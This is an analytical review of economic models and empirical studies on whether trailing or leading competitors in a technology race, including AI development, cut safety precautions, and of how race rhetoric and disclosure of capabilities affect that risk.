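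Each side has one of three levels of knowledge and can see the other's level. At the end of each period, a side below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. In each period, a side can wait, implement fully (use the strongest version it can build) or implement partially (use a version one level weaker). A side at level 1 has no weaker version, so it must implement fully or wait.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race continues. Full implementation causes a disaster with probability δ₀ and partial implementation with a smaller probability, δ₁. After an attempt with the level 1 version, the race continues with probability σ₁ and ends with probability 1 − σ₁, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance". For the level 2 version, the probability that the race continues is σ₂, which is smaller than σ₁ because a more powerful version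 is more likely to end the race.

The side using the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, each side has a 50% chance of going first. A side that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives each side −1. These are the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues, with 1 subtracted from each.

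The question is whether the race is more dangerous when the two sides are tied at level 2 or when one is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If there is more than one equilibrium, Stafford and colleagues take the one with the lowest chance of disaster. Their Proposition 2 makes the answer depend on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody uses the technology before mastering it, and the chance of disaster is zero in both cases.
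- If it is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the tie is more dangerous.
- If it is above τ, the gap is more dangerous.

The proposition holds if partial implementation is safe enough, full implementation is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or fast enough. In simulations, the general pattern also appears in many other cases.

Both thresholds come from comparing the chance of winning with the chance of disaster. If two tied sides wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. If one of them tries partial implementation instead, its expected payoff changes by (1 − σ₁)e/2 − δ₁. This change is positive when e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁, which is the lower threshold.

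A laggard that waits while the leader is already using the technology can expect a payoff close to −e. It therefore has about twice as much to gain from trying as a tied side does, but its attempt is riskier because it has to implement fully. Trying is better than waiting if e(1 − σ₁) is greater than roughly δ₀. This approximation ignores the small chance that the laggard will catch up while it waits.

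To illustrate the proposition, Stafford and colleagues set δ₀ at 0.11, δ₁ at 0.01, σ₂ at 0.75 and α at 0.01. The lower threshold is then 0.02, and the proposition places τ somewhere between 0.02 and 0.15. Solving the model with these values puts it at about 0.11 and gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Enmity | Low-tech performance | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster with a gap | Chance of disaster if tied |
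|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 14% | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 12% | Waits | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Implements at once | 41% | 6.8% |

The bottom row shows a capable laggard, meaning one whose existing technology gives it a large enough chance of winning to be worth the danger. That chance is still small, at 3% per attempt, and each attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster.

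The laggard tries anyway because waiting is worth about −0.88 to it. A victory would improve its position by 0.88, and a disaster would worsen it by only 0.12. Weighted by their probabilities, these amount to an expected gain of about 0.026 and an expected loss of about 0.013. At an enmity of 0.7, waiting is worth about −0.70, so the expected gain falls to 0.021, the expected loss rises to 0.033, and the laggard waits.

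A difference of two percentage points in low-tech performance is enough to change whether the laggard waits or gambles. At 12%, an attempt has only a 1% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Even at an enmity of 0.9 this is a bad bet, so the laggard leaves the race to the leader unless it reaches level 2.

If the capable laggard catches up, it becomes safer even though it is just as hostile. At level 2, it can use a version as powerful as its previous one, but with a 1% chance of disaster per attempt instead of 11%. It also has an even chance of winning, so it has less need to take big risks. In the bottom row, catching up reduces the chance of disaster from 41% to 6.8%.

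A competitor that is hopelessly behind and improves its technology may have to go through a stage where it is capable but still behind before it catches up. Stafford and colleagues expect it to become more reckless as it begins to catch up.

The table also shows that a tie is more dangerous than a gap at medium enmity, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At high enmity, the gap is six times as dangerous as the tie if the laggard is capable. With these numbers, a frustrated laggard is a much greater concern than a close contest for anyone trying to prevent a disaster in such a race.

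### Why the leader may hurry too

A disaster caused by the laggard would also hurt the leader. The leader can prevent it by winning first, so it may use its technology earlier, or in a more powerful form, than it would if the laggard were waiting. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the incentive for a preventive attack.

With the values in the bottom row of the table, the leader stays with partial implementation. Full implementation would guarantee it the first try and give it a 25% chance of ending the race in each period, but that includes an 11% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff would fall from −0.51 to −0.54. With other values, the leader does implement fully, and there are then two reckless competitors instead of one.

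This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the side that causes it, because the leader then gains nothing by preventing the laggard's accidents. Stafford and colleagues find that Proposition 2 still holds in that case. The capable laggard takes risks because it hates losing, whether or not a disaster would also harm others.

Safer technology can increase the overall chance of disaster. In the model, when enmity is 0.7 and low-tech performance is 14%, the laggard waits if full implementation carries an 11% danger. If safety researchers reduce that danger to 9%, the laggard decides an attempt is worth the risk, and the overall chance of disaster rises from about 7% to about 34%. Larger improvements would eventually lower it again, and at higher enmity, where the laggard was already making attempts, even a small improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and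 they suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a modest safety advance until they have a bigger one to share.

The results also suggest that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and think it would probably be better to reduce enmity or discourage both sides from using the technology. Their caution seems right, because the effect of changing the gap depends on quantities that nobody could measure to within two percentage points. Help meant to bring a hopeless laggard level with the leader could leave it capable but still behind.

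The model is also limited in what it can show about a competitor that thinks it has lost, because a laggard that waits is still in the race. It can keep learning without sacrificing anything and may still catch up, and the race ends only when somebody wins or causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a race that ended when the laggard gave up would be quite different. They expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the moment such a race stops being competitive, because both would make the most difference then. Liu's leader fits that guess, since it starts gambling only when its rival is about to quit.

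## What experiments and real contests show about competitors who trail

The models above assume that competitors work out their best choice and make it, but real people who fall behind might panic, copy their rival or keep trying out of pride. Researchers have studied how people behave when they trail in laboratory games and in professional sport, where the records are good, but hardly any of this work involves safety. The main exception is an AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who concluded that falling behind makes people less careful, though their data support this less well than the paper's title suggests.

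### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got.

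A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had taken the most steps by then won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize equally. Each round also paid a few points:

| Own choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
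| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything a participant had earned in the race. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it never affected the rival's earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

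These rules make it tempting to choose Unsafe just once. If the rival chooses Safe throughout a race of nine rounds, the expected length, one Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. The risk of a setback is then only 10% even in the most dangerous version. But if both sides give in to temptation every time, they tie, and their expected earnings depend heavily on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
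|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' taste for gambles, measured in a separate task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and their taste for gambles made no detectable difference.

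In the 10% version, which was added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the contrast is large enough. However, 69% of these participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and the difference between the versions is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other personal characteristics.

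### Whether falling behind made people less careful

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory and some could be flukes. They analysed 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rivals. A rival's Unsafe choice made a participant who had chosen Safe in the same round more likely to choose Unsafe next. The coefficient is 0.607, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. If there were no effect, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.002 (the p-value).

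Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) had people compete in repeated tournaments and found that the last winner's choice strongly affected how much risk the others took in the next round. Risk-taking fell when the researchers stopped telling participants what the winner had chosen.

The evidence on position is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step ahead lowers the tendency to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance one step ahead and a 57% chance one step behind.

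This result depends on controlling for what each participant did in the first round. Without that control, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered to test the effect of risk preferences, the p-value for position is 0.064. The effect of the rival's last choice is also weaker in that model, at 0.282 with a p-value of 0.057. The model allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout, so some of the apparent copying may be due to similar people happening to be paired.

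The bigger difficulty is that the figure of −0.296 applies only when both participants chose Safe in the previous round. The analysis also estimates how the effect of position changes after other choices. Adding up the coefficients gives the following chances of choosing Unsafe, if we assume for the sake of comparison that a participant who is level always has a 50% chance:

| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
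|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

In the bottom two rows, the participant who is behind is the more careful one. This reversal comes from the coefficient for the combination of position and one's own previous Unsafe choice, which is 0.466 with a p-value of 0.011. The statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the headline effect it reverses. Fernández Domingos and Han do not test the combined effects in the bottom two rows, which may be indistinguishable from zero. But Unsafe was the more common choice, so the top row probably doesn't describe the typical situation. When they estimate a single average effect of position across all situations, participants who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, although that result isn't statistically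 significant either.

These data could mask a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe while the rival chooses Safe, so people who like choosing Unsafe will tend to be in front. Controlling for the first choice removes some of this problem but probably not all of it. We also can't learn much from the fact that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, since nobody can win any other way under these rules.

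Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who each follow one of four rules: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. None of these rules depends on who is ahead, yet the simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three versions of the experiment. Copying may therefore explain much of what participants did.

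### What a losing participant had at stake

The payoffs also make it hard to tell why a participant who was behind would choose Unsafe. Unsafe paid 1.4 points more per round than Safe whatever the rival did, and losers could not suffer a setback. A participant who had given up on winning could therefore choose Unsafe to collect a little extra money at no risk, and this would look the same as a desperate attempt to catch up.

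Losers had little money to protect. Under the rules, the loser of a nine-round race finishes with between 5.4 and 16.6 points, worth 11 to 33 pence.

In the 90% version, losing could even be better than winning. If one participant always chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards, the second stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points on average. The winner averages only 11.8, because nine times out of ten the winner loses everything to a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that deliberately staying behind is safer when the risk is this high. Some participants who trailed may therefore have been content to stay behind.

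Nobody told the participants that they had lost, and usually they hadn't until the race ended. The largest possible gap after five rounds was 2.5 steps. Someone that far behind could draw level in five more rounds by always choosing Unsafe if the rival always chose Safe, and there was a 33% chance that the race would last that long. The experiment therefore studied people who were behind but could still win, and it doesn't show whether people who are certain of defeat become careful or careless.

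### Whether people who trail try less hard

Laboratory experiments give some support to the discouragement effect. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's predictions that leaders try harder than followers and that both try harder as the gap closes.

Neither prediction was very accurate. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and the relationship between investment and the gap mostly did not match the model. Even when the gap grew wide, the leader could not behave as if it had no rival. Competitors who were level did invest more near the end, but Zizzo found that people generally invested more as they made progress, which could happen without anyone responding to a rival.

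*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes an experiment that fits the theory better. Pairs of strangers, who could see each other's position, competed in races without a fixed end. Some pairs started level, and in others one participant had a head start. Participants made the most effort when they were level, less when they led, and the least when they trailed. Followers were also less likely to win, as expected given that they started further from the target and then invested less.

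People in the laboratory do get discouraged, but a small deficit does not always make them give up, unlike in the models where the smallest lead settles the race. One reason may be that participants earn only small sums and have already set aside the time for the experiment, so they have little to lose by trying.

Professional golfers have much more at stake. Brown (2011) compared how the same golfers played in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods during the years when he dominated the sport. Golfers who face Woods start level with him but are less likely to win, so the study tests how people act when they expect to lose rather than when they are already behind.

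Brown found that highly ranked golfers needed about 0.6 more strokes in the first round when Tiger Woods was playing, and about 1.4 more over the whole tournament. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* reports that Brown found no sign that his rivals were taking more risks. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. Brown concluded that the other golfers didn't try as hard when they thought he would win.

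Connolly and Rendleman (2014) objected that the result weakens if one adds tournaments that Brown left out. They also pointed out that all the golfers in a tournament face the same conditions, such as the position of the holes. If a tournament with Woods happens to be unusually hard, everyone's score gets worse at once, and an analysis that treats each golfer's score as separate evidence will be too confident. (Brown had reported that her findings survived such a correction.)

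Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) repeated Brown's study in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* Their closest replication found an effect of almost 0.9 strokes in the first round, which was larger than Brown's. Adding the missing tournaments lowered the estimate to about 0.7, and when they also allowed for shared conditions, the margin of error just reached zero. They estimated an effect of 1.1 strokes over the whole tournament, but with so much uncertainty that the true effect could easily be zero.

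Babington and colleagues then looked for the same effect in women's golf, where Annika Sörenstam dominated, and in alpine skiing, where Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn did. They found no convincing evidence that the top competitors did worse when the star took part. In women's golf, highly ranked players took 0.1 more strokes in the first round when Sörenstam played but 0.6 fewer over the tournament, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

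Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) found that golfers whom the tour randomly paired with Woods did no worse than others, and Babington and colleagues also count this against Brown. This objection seems weak. Being paired with Woods might make a golfer nervous, but everyone in the tournament has to beat him to win, whether or not they are paired with him.

The replications cast doubt on Brown's result but don't refute it. If top golfers do get discouraged, the effect is small, perhaps one stroke in about 70. We should also expect little discouragement in golf because second place still earns a large prize. The winner of a men's tournament gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up gets 10.8%, so a golfer who is sure that Woods will win still has reason to play well. Babington and colleagues also mention a study by Boudreau and colleagues, in a setting closer to a technology race, which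 found a similar effect among less skilled computer programmers when a star programmer took part in the contest.

### Risk just behind the leader and far behind

Effort and risk are separate choices, but they are hard to tell apart in most sports. Weightlifting is an exception because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight is riskier because the lifter is more likely to fail but gains more from success. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore measure how much risk each lifter meant to take, whatever the result.

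In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied more than 41,000 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete makes three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and the best lift of each kind counts towards the total. Because rankings change a lot during a competition, the researchers could compare the same athlete in different positions on the same day, accounting for the previous weight and whether the athlete had lifted it.

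Lifters took the least risk when they were in front. The extra weight that they attempted in other positions, by the most direct of these comparisons, was:

| Position before the attempt | Extra weight compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |
| Below 17th | No clear difference |

Luck on earlier attempts affects both a lifter's position and the next weight they announce, which can distort this comparison. When Genakos and Pagliero correct for this, the extra weight lifters announce still peaks at sixth place, but the peak rises to 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, the extra weight falls faster than in the uncorrected estimate, and somewhere between 11th and 15th place lifters announce what they would if they were leading.

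Other details suggest that this is about the chance of gaining places. After the step from first to second, the largest jump between neighbouring positions is from third to fourth, where a lifter drops out of the medals. Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true.

Lifters in 17th place, who usually have little chance of a medal, become about as cautious as the leader. This resembles the earlier example, in which gambling had a downside and the competitors furthest behind chose not to gamble.

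The added risk is modest. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the 1.8 kg that a lifter adds in sixth place lowers it by about 2 points. Trailing lifters also show no sign that they stop trying. With the same weight on the bar, a lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of being near the top.

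Laboratory evidence on how position affects risk-taking is more limited. In Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), two competitors chose between a safe strategy and a risky one, and sometimes one of them started with a lead. In theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether their gambles tend to succeed and fail together. The participants mostly chose as the theory predicted.

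If both sides make the same bet, as Cabral's two superconductor laboratories could, the gap between them stays the same. The leader therefore has a reason to copy the trailing side's gamble.

Evidence from team sports and finance is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite research in which losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution, and two studies in which mutual funds with poor results halfway through the year made riskier investments afterwards. But *Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested whether professional teams that were behind took more risks in the final stage, when they had "nothing to lose", and could not confirm that they did.

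In the skiing data, the weakest men may even have been more careful when they faced a rival they had almost no chance of beating. Babington and colleagues estimate that the weakest group in the men's downhill failed to finish about 8 percentage points less often when Maier raced than when he was absent. Skiers who take a more dangerous line down the mountain are more likely to crash or miss a gate, so the lower rate suggests that these men took less risk. There was no such pattern among the women who raced against Vonn.

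### How far this applies to companies and states

Of these studies, only the weightlifting study measures risk-taking from the leader to the back of the field. In it, competitors just behind the leader took more risk, and those far behind took less. The AI race experiment could not have found this pattern because its analysis used a model in which each additional step behind has the same effect. Zizzo's results partly fit the pattern, since only followers who were far behind invested less than the leaders. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one sport, where the differences in risk were small.

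None of these contests involved a gamble that could cause a disaster for everyone. A lifter who fails wastes an attempt, but keeps any weight already lifted and does the other lifters no harm. In the AI race experiment, a setback affected only the person who had taken the risk. If a gamble could hurt both sides, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because they would bear only part of the damage. The mutual funds come closest, because their managers gambled with clients' money, but the losses did not spread beyond the clients.

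Companies and states also have options and incentives that the people in these studies lacked. A golfer who expects to lose to Woods can play for second place, but a company or state that has fallen behind may also be able to merge with the leader or sabotage it. A company can move its staff to another product, and its investors may prefer a big risk to a small loss. A state may regard a rival's victory as a threat to its survival, which would give it a stronger reason to avoid coming second than a weightlifter has.

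A more useful experiment would tell some participants, truthfully, that they could no longer win. Either side's unsafe choices could wipe out both sides' earnings, and the loser would be paid enough to have something to protect. If participants who knew they had lost still chose the unsafe option, neither a hope of catching up nor the absence of a penalty could explain it.

Even then, the participants would know exactly where they stood. Weightlifters can see their rivals' attempts on a public board, and people in the AI race experiment saw the gap after every round. But AI companies and governments have to guess how far ahead or behind they are, often from what their rivals choose to tell them.

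## What changes when positions are hidden, misjudged or announced

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race often becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they and their rivals stand. It is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

### Three states of knowledge

The rules are the same as before, except that each team's capability is now a random number between 0 and μ. Dropping all precautions gains a team only 1, so the larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than carelessness.

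For n teams with enmity e, the results are:

| What the teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

Safety cannot exceed 1. The formulas for disaster hold in the first row if μ is below en, in the second if μ is below en − e + 1, and in the third if μ is at least e.

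When two teams have the maximum enmity of 1 and μ is 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither knows either team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it expects to suffer from its own carelessness half the time. This is enough to make it choose a safety level of 0.75.

Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones lose this reason to be careful. A team with a capability of 0.3 has a 20% chance of winning, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it chooses a safety level of 0.15. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.6. Only a team at the top of the range still chooses 0.75. Strong teams don't compensate for the carelessness of weak ones, because they now have to stay ahead of rivals that may have dropped most of their precautions.

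When everyone knows everyone's position, the chance of disaster averages 52% but varies widely with the gap between rivals. In one race in nine, the gap is at least 1, and the leader can be totally safe. In one race in four, the gap is below 0.2, and the chance of disaster is above 80%. Knowing the gap makes distant rivals more cautious and close rivals less so, and with these numbers the average risk is slightly higher than when each team knows only its own position.

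Whether private or public knowledge is safer can depend on μ. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 56% if each team knows only its own and 42% if every team knows them all. As μ grows, private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge. Under private knowledge, only a weak team is careless, so it can win only if every other team is weak too. Under public knowledge, the leader becomes careless whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both of them are.

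Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, since teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that case as an extreme, because states usually have some idea of how to build what they are trying to build. The useful comparison is between private and public knowledge, because a competitor can choose whether to disclose its strength but can't choose to forget it.

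### How luck changes the ranking

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that public knowledge of competitors' positions is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is decisive enough.

In the main simulation, two states with an enmity of 0.9 have capabilities between 0 and 1.44. With these values, the formulas without luck give a chance of disaster of just under 50% under both private and public knowledge, so any difference between the two in the simulation comes from luck. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a side that leads by 0.2 and takes the same precautions as its rival would win 77% of the time.

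The switch happens because close rivals quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part. If both sides know that they are close, each cuts safety for a small gain in performance that would settle the race, but more luck makes that gain worth much less. Under private knowledge, most of the danger comes from weak competitors, and the gap between winner and loser is typically wider. A little luck barely changes either side's chances, so they have less reason to change their behavior. If luck decides nearly everything, nobody takes risks in any of the three cases.

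Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is best early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This advice is hard to follow because nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, and when it becomes decisive, competitors can't easily hide their capabilities from rivals who have watched them closely for years.

### When a competitor is wrong about its position

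In all these cases, competitors may lack information but are never misinformed, whereas real competitors often will be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so the sides will probably disagree about who is ahead.

The rule for a competitor's best choice in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues makes it possible to work out what such mistakes do, although they did not publish these results. Suppose enmity is 0.8, one side acts on a gap that it has misjudged, and its rival knows the true gap but doesn't notice the mistake. Each cell gives the chance of disaster without the mistake and then with it:

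| Mistake | No luck | m = 10 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.4, thinks it is behind by 0.4 | 50% → 90% | 56% → 77% | 39% → 56% |
| Behind by 0.8, thinks it is level | 0% → 100% | 18% → 22% | 12% → 9% |
| Level, thinks it is behind by 0.8 | 100% → 100% | 75% → 73% | 50% → 52% |

A leader that wrongly believes it is behind gives up much of its safety for a victory it would probably have had anyway, and the risk rises at every level of decisiveness in the table. Without luck, the laggard couldn't overtake such a hasty leader even by dropping every precaution.

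*A laggard that wrongly thinks it is level.* If luck plays no part, a leader with a gap of 0.8 takes full precautions because it expects the laggard to accept defeat. A laggard that thinks it is level drops all its precautions, wins, and causes a disaster. If the leader notices the mistake in time, it can stay in front by cutting its own safety to just below 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the gap is wider than 1, the laggard can't win, and its mistake is harmless unless losers can also cause disasters.

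When luck also affects who wins, the same mistake has a small effect and can make the race safer. A side that thinks it is level expects its rival to be careless, so it has less to lose from a disaster. But it also thinks it has a good chance of winning, which gives it more reason to make sure its own technology works. The first effect is stronger at m = 10 and the second at m = 5.

When a competitor is level with its rival but believes it is beaten, the mistake hardly reduces the risk of disaster unless the rival notices. When luck plays no part, the rival still takes no precautions and wins, so the risk stays the same. If the rival does notice, it can be more careful too, and the chance of disaster falls to 80%, or almost to zero if the discouraged side has chosen total safety. When luck does play a part, the mistake changes the risk by about two percentage points, and the direction again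 depends on decisiveness.

These results leave out the choices to quit and to gamble. Where research costs money, a company that wrongly thinks it is beaten may close its project, which a rival would notice sooner than a private change in precautions. A company that wrongly thinks it is behind may bet on a risky shortcut that it didn't need. So the last row probably understates how much good or harm despair can do. The first row is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on what the rival notices or on how decisive the race is.

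### Claims about who is winning

A competitor that can gain from its rival's mistakes has a reason to cause them. Discouraged rivals try less hard, so a leader may want to look further ahead than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples of states trying to deter rivals by demonstrating what they could do.

Claiming to have won can backfire in two ways. The rival may believe the claim and hurry to catch up instead of giving up, as the United States did when it believed Soviet boasts about missiles in the 1950s. Or the proof that accompanies the claim may help the rival. According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. The Chinese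 company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Hiding one's strength avoids both problems. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race, partly because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were.

Competitors also make claims to their own side, and a company or an army that says it is losing may get money or lighter rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how American technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for military contracts, government support and less regulation. The article reports that OpenAI invoked this threat in every proposal it made for the government's AI plan. It also accepts that some of the people making these arguments sincerely believe them.

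We should expect people who want resources for an AI race to describe it as close, or as one they are about to lose, whatever they privately think, because funders have little reason to fund a hopeless competitor or a comfortable leader. If people would say this in any position, we learn almost nothing from the claim about where they stand. A claim that goes against the speaker's interests, such as a company telling its investors that it has fallen behind, is better evidence.

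A close race can also be used to justify haste. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win. The argument assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that winning without them makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country gains very little by giving up safety for speed.

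That figure supports Abiri's case only up to a point, because people who want to hurry can also cite it. If leads disappear within months, a country loses little by pausing to test its systems. But a shrinking lead also frightens a leader, and in the models above, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety most.

Arbel and Tokson argue that a race can pressure a company to neglect safety, or give an excuse to one that wanted to neglect it anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because the difference lies in what the company's managers believe.

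### Whether talk of a race creates one

Race rhetoric meant to win funding at home is also heard abroad. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were early in treating this rhetoric as a danger separate from those of an actual race. They warned that it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind was less dangerous for countries than believing in a race and deploying unsafe systems as a result.

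Arbel and Tokson describe how talk of an AI race could start one. One country calls AI a contest it must win and invests accordingly. A second country sees that investment as a threat and invests in response, which the first takes as proof that it was right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself looks like aggression to another.

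In the models, talk can also reduce safety without any extra investment. When positions are public and luck plays no part, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If talk of a fight for survival raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, even though neither side has become more capable. Talk may also make a race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can increase risk for this reason.

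Some evidence suggests that the first part of this process is under way. In 2025, the American government published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and the public in both countries talked about DeepSeek's reasoning model. American officials saw China's success with restricted chips as a reason to tighten restrictions, while Chinese state media saw it as proof that restrictions had failed. Each government found support in the same event for what it was already doing. This shows how a belief in a race can survive contrary evidence, but not that the belief caused either side to spend more or take less care.

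Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writing that the idea of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI started as fiction and in important ways still is. He and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They say that China's leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy, and that the race to AGI is between American companies.

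Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that its government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a large state project would require. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and China's March 2026 five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring ways to develop it. Published plans are also weak evidence about a state that may have reasons to hide its intentions. The lack of centralized computing power is better evidence, since a project on that scale would be hard to conceal.

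Several of these works agree partly because they share an author. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the article in The Wire China and the research behind the Transformer article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on him for its account of who promotes the story. Its further claim that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold is a prediction rather than an observation.

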